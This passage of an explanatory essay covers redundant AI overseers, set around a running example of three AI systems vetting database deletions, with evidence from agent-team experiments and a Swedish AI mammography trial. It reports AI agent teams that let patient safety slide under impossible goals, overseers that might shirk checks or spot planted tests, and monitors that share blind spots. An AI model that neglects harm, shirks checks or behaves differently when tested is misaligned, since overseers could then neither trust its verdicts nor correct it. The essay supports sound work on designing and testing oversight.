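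The lead pilot queried the helicopters electronically and got no reliable reply. He flew past them, checked his book of aircraft silhouettes and decided that they were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. He then asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He fired on one of them without saying that he had not identified them.

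Two people had nominally checked the target, but one had checked it badly and the other had not checked it at all. Shirking was only part of the cause. Both pilots had been told repeatedly that there were no friendly helicopters in the area, and their training pictures showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks that these two helicopters carried. A conscientious second look could easily have produced the same mistake. Leveson and colleagues also cite an official who said that investigators had found more than 130 separate errors.

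When an overseer on an AI panel returns only "approved", it might have searched the records and found no live accounts, or it might just have seen nothing obviously wrong with the request. As an easy precaution, the company could require each approval to list which records the overseer opened and what it looked for. Its software could then compare that list with the access log.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the fault. That may be true, but the crash can't show it, because nobody knows how many other faults the reviewers caught or what ten reviewers would have missed.

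### One manager and eight coders

Experimental evidence now indicates that AI agents also leave problems to others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

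The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice, and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

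Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could not message one another. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, programs written by teams scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

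More capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves when working alone, or even from its behaviour in a team with a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to repair the sepsis teams. The table gives the change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team.

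| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. Only using both reliably brought the teams back to the range of single agents.

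In some teams, coders needed a reviewer's approval before they could finish their part, but this did not reliably close the gap, whether the review came from separate reviewers, other coders or the manager. Telling reviewers to look specifically for dangers to the whole system did not reliably close it either, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Making only one of the eight coders responsible worked much better.

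To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, to 16.8 after they also adjusted for noticing the missed cases, and to 3.9 after they adjusted for attempts to fix the program.

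These figures fit diffusion of responsibility, and the biggest drop came from whether anyone acted on a problem. They don't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's final score, which might have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same three behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap.

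The safety score counts missed cases but ignores unnecessary treatment, so a program that treated every patient would score 100%. This limitation matters for any overseer. Some of the improvement came from greater caution, which also raised the teams' costs. Srinivasan and colleagues think the safety document worked mainly by encouraging caution, since it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm.

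The study applies to panels of rivals only by analogy. Its agents all ran on one model and divided the work, so a coder that kept to its own part was following its instructions. The three database overseers come from different developers, and each must judge the whole deletion, so none can reasonably conclude that live accounts are another overseer's responsibility. An overseer could shirk only by doing its check less thoroughly because it expects the other two to do the same check.

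### Testing for shirking directly

Shehata and Li's trials are closer to a direct test, because some of their prompts mentioned another checker without giving its opinion. Accuracy barely changed except in one combination of model and text. This suggests that shirking is usually small among duplicated AI checkers, but that a company can't rule it out for its own panel.

The company could test this with its planted deletions. In half of the trials, it would tell each overseer that no other system will check the deletion, and in the other half, that two other systems will also examine it. With about 200 harmful deletions in each half, the test would detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% about 80% of the time. It would need about 700 in each half to detect a rise from 10% to 15% as reliably.

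Bunn recommended something similar for guards, using the results of the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged with harmless weapons to measure how effectiveness changes with the size of the force. He noted that guards always knew when a mock attack was under way and would probably shirk less then. An overseer that recognises planted deletions as a test would spoil the measurement in the same way.

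If the test does find shirking, the company can try not mentioning the other overseers in each one's instructions, which was never an option with guards. Each overseer would then be in much the same position as the spare parts that Sagan contrasted with people. This won't work if the overseers can infer from shared logs or the form of the request that there are others. It also won't keep the company's own staff from shirking, since they know how many overseers there are.

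### When several agents could have prevented the harm

A separate line of research uses logic to analyze shared responsibility. In this work, an agent is responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome no matter what the others did.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with the US Constitution. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. They call any such case diffusion of responsibility and consider it generally undesirable, because each side can blame the other.

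A formal proof shows that a group can completely avoid diffusion of responsibility only through an "elected dictatorship", in which, however the decision unfolds, one agent at some point can alone choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. The proof covers agents who act in turn and know what the others have done, so it doesn't apply directly to sealed verdicts, which overseers give without seeing each other's.

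The opposite defect is a responsibility gap, in which nobody could have prevented the harm alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states where a board and a governor must both support clemency to stop an execution. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible in this sense, because neither could have stopped the execution alone. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) observes that university administrators often pass unpopular decisions to committees, and proves that, for the class of decisions it covers, only elected dictatorships have no gap.

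Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat the same overlap of power as protection. They say an arrangement has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. If two agents could each have prevented a harm, one faulty or malicious agent can't cause it alone. With *k* + 1 such agents, even *k* of them acting together can't cause it.

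In one of Mohsen and Naumov's examples, six factories share three lakes. Each factory borders two lakes and must dump its waste into one of them. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If a single AI agent makes all six decisions, its error can kill the fish. If one agent controls the first three factories and a second controls the other three, either can save the fish by spreading its waste evenly across the lakes. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if any way of dividing up the decisions provides *k*-oversight, then *k* agents are enough to provide it.

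Naumov is an author of both the 2025 and the 2026 papers, so they don't represent opposing sides. The same property makes it harder to assign blame for a harm but helps to prevent it. These goals conflict directly in the database panel if, for example, the three overseers give sealed verdicts and a harmful deletion goes through.

| Rule | Overseers that could have guaranteed a stop | In the language of these papers |
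|---|---|---|
| Any alarm stops the deletion | All three | Diffusion, and 3-oversight |
| A majority stops it | None | A responsibility gap |
| Only a unanimous panel stops it | None | A responsibility gap |

The definition is strict. When a panel that decides by majority votes two to one for a harmful deletion, either overseer that approved it could have prevented it by objecting, but neither could have been sure of that in advance.

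These papers count who could have stopped a harm, not who would have noticed it. Three overseers with a shared blind spot still have 3-oversight under the any-alarm rule, even though all three will approve the same harmful deletions. In the sepsis experiment, reviewers could block a coder's work, but the teams still did badly. Srinivasan and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that Naumov and Tao study a notion of blame, while their own work measures whether agents that would prevent a harm alone fail to do so in a team.

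### One decider, several checkers

When a harmful outcome is possible, no arrangement can satisfy both definitions, because one allows at most one responsible agent and the other requires at least two. A company can still address the concerns behind both by separating the job of finding problems from that of making decisions.

The three overseers would each examine the whole deletion and submit a sealed verdict with the evidence they had checked. Any alarm would put the deletion on hold. One named person would then decide whether to release it and record the reason. That person could also call in for review any deletion that had drawn no alarm, so someone would always have the authority to stop a deletion. The company would score each overseer on its own misses and false alarms, so that the panel's results could not conceal an overseer's poor work.

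If a harmful deletion goes through, the company knows who made the final decision. If an overseer raised an alarm, the company can ask why the decider overruled it. If none did, the log shows that each of the three missed the deletion, and the decider has to explain why nobody had tested the panel on deletions of that kind. One overseer's mistake still isn't enough to let a harmful deletion through, because either of the others can alert the decider. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment also had one clear responsibility and authority over the whole program, but didn't have these independent checks.

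The decider is the weak point. If three overseers share a 3% blind spot and every alarm is final, they miss about 30 of every 1,000 harmful deletions. If a decider who is wrong 2% of the time can overrule alarms, about 50 get through. But the decider also reduces the number of harmless deletions stopped per million cases from about 142,500 to about 2,850.

For the few deletions that could ruin the company, it could require two people to approve the release of a held request. If their errors were independent, misses would fall back to about 31 in 1,000, and applying the rule to every case would leave about 5,600 harmless deletions blocked. But if the second person signs whatever the first has signed, misses return to 50 in 1,000, so the two should decide separately and give their own reasons.

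## What duplication costs and where it is worth paying for

A company that adds overseers takes on expenses beyond the price of their verdicts. The table compares one overseer with a panel of three under the any-alarm rule. It uses the error rates from the running example, in which 1,000 of a million proposed deletions are harmful, and an assumed 1% chance that each overseer fails to answer.

| Per million deletions | One overseer | Three overseers |
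|---|---|---|
| Verdicts to pay for | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harmless deletions stopped | 49,950 | about 142,500 |
| Staff hours to review every stopped deletion, at five minutes each | about 4,200 | about 12,000 |
| Deletions with at least one verdict missing | 10,000 | about 29,700 |
| Outside developers that receive customer records | 1 | 3 |

Computing is the easiest of these costs to budget for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast decision models, describes a test in which language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times more than a small specialised judge and took 28 to 350 times longer. Their accuracy differed significantly from the small judge's in at most 8 of 27 comparisons, so adding a second check need not be expensive.

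Delay grows with the size of the panel because the software has to wait for the slowest member. If each overseer independently takes more than ten seconds on 5% of deletions, a panel of three takes that long on about 14%. But a stopped deletion may wait hours for a person, so most of the delay probably comes from false alarms.

Each added connection can also fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 ended after a model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

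The database company therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts. Counting them as alarms would stop about 25,400 more harmless deletions per million. Counting them as approvals would raise misses only from 1 to 1.3 per 1,000 harmful deletions if the failures are random. But a content filter is most likely to block requests that look dangerous, and those are the requests on which the company most needs a verdict.

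### Costs that fall on other people

Some losses fall on users and don't appear in the budget of the company that runs the panel. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an AI assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor stops the application. The monitor acted correctly by the usual standards, but the tenant loses the deposit and never gets to decide whether the flat was worth handing over the documents. A false alarm could cause the same harm without protecting anyone.

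Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, looked for such costs in Chinese public-private partnerships, in which companies build or run infrastructure for the government. Contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy, but only above a certain level of redundancy. Contracts with higher compliance costs were more likely to end early. Fewer jurisdictions and more centralised legislation weakened the link between redundancy and compliance costs.

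The study by Xiong and colleagues is only loosely comparable to an AI panel. It describes local governments that create posts to suit the people available, which then leads to more required approvals. That is closer to overstaffing than to three reviewers checking the same request, and the evidence is correlational. Still, a company that counted only its own staff's time would miss the kind of burden the study measured.

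Adding overseers also gives more parties access to sensitive material. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of leaking the customer records in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. Withholding the records isn't a good solution, since Ghafouri's clinical judges did far worse when they couldn't see the evidence. Bhatia and Neuman describe a similar choice when agents from different companies work together. One agent can send only a confidence score, which the other can't check, or send the evidence and expose its company's internal conversations.

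### A rule for adding an overseer

An extra overseer is worth adding if the harm it prevents exceeds its running cost plus the cost of the extra reviews:

*D* × *H* > *C* + *A* × *R*.

Here *D* is the number of extra harmful cases caught, *H* the harm from missing one, *C* the overseer's running cost, *A* the number of extra reviews, and *R* the cost of each review, including any harm to people who have to wait.

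Going from one overseer to three under the any-alarm rule adds about 92,500 reviews of harmless deletions. If the overseers' errors are independent, the panel catches 99 more harmful deletions, or one for about every 935 extra reviews. If there are 3% of harmful deletions that none of the three can detect, the panel catches only 69.6 more, or one for about every 1,330 extra reviews.

These averages hide a large difference between the second overseer and the third. The next table assumes that a verdict costs 5 cents and a review costs $10.

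| Step | Extra reviews | Cost per extra catch, independent errors | Cost per extra catch, 3% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the second overseer | about 47,500 | about $5,800 | about $8,100 |
| Adding the third | about 45,100 | about $55,600 | about $107,000 |
| Adding both | about 92,500 | about $10,400 | about $14,700 |

If a wrongful deletion costs the company $20,000, it should stop at two overseers, because the third costs far more than it saves, even if errors are independent. Judging by the bottom row, the company would buy both the second and the third, so each addition has to pass the test separately.

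Computing makes up only about a tenth of these costs. Even if verdicts were free, the second overseer would still cost about $5,300 for each extra catch, so falling AI prices won't strengthen the case for duplication much unless false alarms or reviews also become cheaper.

Blanken and Lepore derived a similar rule for military units. Suppose a task is worth *V*, a unit costs *C*, and each unit succeeds with probability *p*. If failures are independent, a second unit is worth fielding when

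(1 − *p*)*pV* > *C*.

The left side is the value of the task multiplied by the chance that the first unit fails and the second succeeds. If the second unit always succeeds when the first fails, the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*V* > *C*. This is why they favour units that fail under different conditions, such as aircraft, which bad weather grounds, and tanks, which get stuck in spring mud.

When units are reliable, a pair that never fails together is only slightly better than a pair that fails independently. If *p* is 0.9, a second unit is worth 10% of *V* if the two never fail together, 9% if their failures are independent, and about 6.5% if they share a 3% blind spot. The database company would therefore gain more by removing a shared weakness than by searching for overseers that never fail together.

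Blanken and Lepore's formula leaves out false alarms because a second unit in their model either helps or goes unused. For the second overseer, the formula would give a cost of about $560 per extra catch, a tenth of the true figure. It fits a spare radio link much better than a panel where each member can stop the work.

Blanken and Lepore also give a reason to pay for duplication that is largely unrelated to failure rates. A principal that can't judge one agency's work may be able to compare it with a rival's. When the US Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos said it couldn't be done, and the rival laboratory at Livermore promised it within five years. The Navy tested the missile in May 1962. This story comes from Edward Teller, who made the promise for Livermore. By contrast, Blanken and Lepore find it hard to justify the Marine Corps's special operations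 command, announced in 2005, because expanding the existing special forces would have been far cheaper.

### When the reviewers can't keep up

The cost rule assumes that someone reviews every stopped deletion properly. One overseer stops about 50,900 deletions, including harmful ones, which take two people a year to review. If the company adds two more overseers but no reviewers, the three stop about 143,500. The two reviewers have time for about a third of them and release the rest unread.

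If the reviewers choose which ones to read at random, 646 of the 1,000 harmful deletions get through even if the reviewers never make a mistake, compared with 100 under one overseer. The company would have paid for a more sensitive panel and got much worse protection.

Reviewing the deletions with the most alarms first avoids most of this. The same two people could review every deletion that drew two or three alarms and about a third of those that drew one. About 20 harmful deletions would then get through if errors are independent, or about 40 with the 3% blind spot. The company should therefore make sure its queue shows how many overseers objected before it hires anyone.

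Bhatia and Neuman worry that cautious thresholds will train users to approve everything. They cite research on warning fatigue, in which people who see too many security warnings stop heeding them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, likewise lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems fail.

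Software can also fail to act on warnings. In 31% of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. This evidence is limited because failed runs alone can't show how often a flag prevents a failure, and because an AI model did the annotation. The results still suggest that a company should budget for correcting errors as well as detecting them.

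### One better overseer

The company could spend the same computing budget on one overseer that costs 15 cents a verdict. If that overseer misses 5% of harmful deletions, with no more false alarms than before, the panel with a 3% blind spot catches about 20 more harmful deletions but also stops 92,500 more harmless ones, or about 4,700 for each extra catch. If the single overseer misses 3%, it catches as many harmful deletions as the panel, with about a third of the false alarms.

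Three ordinary judges don't reliably beat one good judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the median score of three language-model judges with the score of the most accurate judge. On tests that used a rating scale, the trio tied the most accurate judge in one condition and trailed it in the others, by as much as 12.8 percentage points.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that comparing systems one at a time can also undervalue a weak one. Radpour's argument, which is not backed by measurements, is that an imperfect AI can still be a useful second check on people in a laboratory if it notices what they miss when tired or inattentive.

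The money might do more good if it were spent on making mistakes reversible. Suppose the company keeps deleted records for 30 days, so that a wrongful deletion does $500 of harm instead of $20,000. Even the second overseer would then cost more than it saves. Bhatia and Neuman similarly want reversibility to be the main factor in how much confidence an AI system needs before it acts.

Undoing an action is not always enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

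### Taking more risk because there is a backup

Overcompensation, another danger Scott Sagan described, means taking more risk because one believes a backup exists. Unlike shirking, it can happen even when the overseers work as hard as ever, because the company takes the extra risk. For example, the company might let its agent propose deletions that it would previously have left to people.

Some extra risk can be reasonable, since a company may buy better oversight so that it can automate more. This becomes a problem when the company relies on a calculated level of safety that the panel doesn't provide. Suppose it multiplies three 10% miss rates and concludes that only 1 in 1,000 harmful deletions will get through. It then relaxes the agent's limits, and the agent proposes ten times as many harmful deletions.

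The company expects 10 of these 10,000 to get past the panel, compared with 100 that got past a single overseer. With a 3% blind spot, about 304 get past. Each overseer performs as well as it did in testing, but the company suffers three times as much harm as before it bought the panel.

There is little evidence that people behave this way with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI. In one, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. In other experiments, incorrect AI advice misled doctors, including some trained in how AI works.

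The colonoscopy study compared two periods, so something else might have changed between them. Sánchez concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. These studies also measure reliance and lost skill, which are not quite the same as overcompensation, and none shows that doctors accepted a bigger risk because they believed the AI would catch their mistakes.

There is even less evidence for AI systems. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much guaranteed reward a model treats as equal to a gamble. Eight of nine models changed their choices when the researchers attached an outside consequence, such as money for a person or a computing cost, and nearly all the reliable changes were towards caution. If a model becomes more careful when its choices matter more, it might become less careful when it expects someone else to prevent the damage. But the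 experiment didn't include a backup, so this is a guess.

Bhatia and Neuman hypothesize that developers will overcompensate, because they have less reason to prevent an AI system's failures if the system can easily and reliably undo them. The database company could adapt the test for shirking by mentioning the panel to its agent in half of the trials and counting the harmful proposals in each half. It should also track harmful proposals after it installs the panel, because the number of misses can grow even as the miss rate falls.

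### Sending only some cases to a second overseer

Selective duplication reserves extra overseers for the cases where they are most likely to help. In the simplest version, which *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested, a small judge gives a verdict and reports its confidence. If the confidence is high enough, that verdict is final. Otherwise a stronger judge decides without seeing the first verdict, and the user pays for the stronger judge only in those cases.

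The threshold depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of another opinion. After the first overseer approves a deletion, let *h* be the chance that the deletion is harmful. A second overseer that catches a share *s* of the harmful deletions that reach it is worth consulting if

*h* × *s* × *H* > *c* + *f* × *R*,

where *c* is the price of one verdict and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With the prices above, the right side is 55 cents. Suppose the records are less valuable and a wrongful deletion costs only $2,000. If errors are independent, a second opinion is then worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 3,300. The average chance after one approval is about 1 in 9,500, so the company should get a second opinion only on deletions that are about three times as risky as average.

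*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) proposes a three-step version for legal cases. A statistical model that is cheap to run reads every case, a language model rereads those that remain uncertain, and a person handles any that the language model can't settle.

Two-step systems, in which a first judge passes some cases on to a second, can save a lot of money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, they matched the best language-model judge on seven test sets for 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. But the first judge has to be reasonably good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a first judge that does little better than chance will pass on 90% to 100% of cases, which eliminates the saving.

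*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows how to divide a budget among several steps. Under the best division, an extra dollar improves accuracy by the same amount at every step. If one step offered more, the user could get better results for the same money by sending more cases there and fewer elsewhere.

Bouchard tested this on five benchmarks with eight models, including GPT-4o and several open models. Using the best two models with a well-chosen threshold raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the others.

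Simulated confidence scores helped to explain why. When a very good score reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model improved results on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when an equally good score also reflected difficulty that the models shared, because the system then sent the later models many questions that they also got wrong. Passing on a question because a model is uncertain therefore helps only if the next overseer is likely to do better.

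### How AI chose the second reader in a mammography trial

The best test of selective duplication comes from breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or a procedure in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. They could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. The table covers those in the AI group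 who received a score.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | about 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | about 14 |

About 7% of the women had a second reader, and 85% of the cancers found were among them. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, which would save one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour 4.6 months of work.

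*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the full trial, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with only seven more false positives in the AI group. The workload again fell by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added data on the cancers that appeared between screenings. Screening detected 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

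Using fewer second readers can't alone explain why radiologists found more cancers. The AI also showed them where to look and how suspicious to be, so even a woman with one human reader was checked by both a radiologist and the AI. The trial therefore supports selective duplication combined with this AI guidance, not selective duplication alone. In the standard group, the second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, and two independent readings might have done better.

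The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed the women. Hernström and colleagues note that the financial benefit depends on the price of the AI system. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much.

If the database company could sort its deletions by risk this well, the riskiest 7% would contain 85% of the harmful ones. The table below shows what happens if only that 7% goes to the full panel, assuming a 3% blind spot and the same individual error rates in both groups.

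| Arrangement | Harmful deletions missed, of 1,000 | Harmless deletions stopped | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer for every deletion | 100 | 49,950 | |
| Three for the riskiest 7%, one for the rest | about 41 | about 56,400 | about 108 |
| Three for every deletion | about 30 | about 142,500 | about 1,330 |

Selective duplication delivers 85% of the full panel's benefit with 7% of its extra false alarms. This result depends almost entirely on the sorting, and the mammography research gives reason for caution about how well sorting works. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between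 screenings, the share stayed at about 45%.

So the upgrade improved the AI mainly on cancers that people were already finding. Some of the other cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no reader could have caught them. But if a score misses the same cases as the first reader, it directs the second reader to the wrong cases. The database company could test for this by planting harmful deletions that look routine and checking their scores. It would learn much less from randomly checking 1% of the low-risk deletions, because that sample would include only one or two harmful ones per million cases.

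Other screening programmes have tried different divisions of labour. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women in which the AI cleared low-risk cases without a radiologist. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven more women for each extra cancer found, compared with about one in the Swedish trial.

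Some hospitals have instead added the AI as a third reader of every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which the AI could send a case to a meeting of radiologists even if both human readers had cleared it. This can catch cases that a sorting system would never send to a second reader, but two people still have to read every mammogram.

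The cut-off for a second reader also needs regular checking. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new cases differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the cut-off. The database company could face the same problem whenever a developer updates the agent, because a cut-off that had selected 7% of deletions might then select 2% or 20%.
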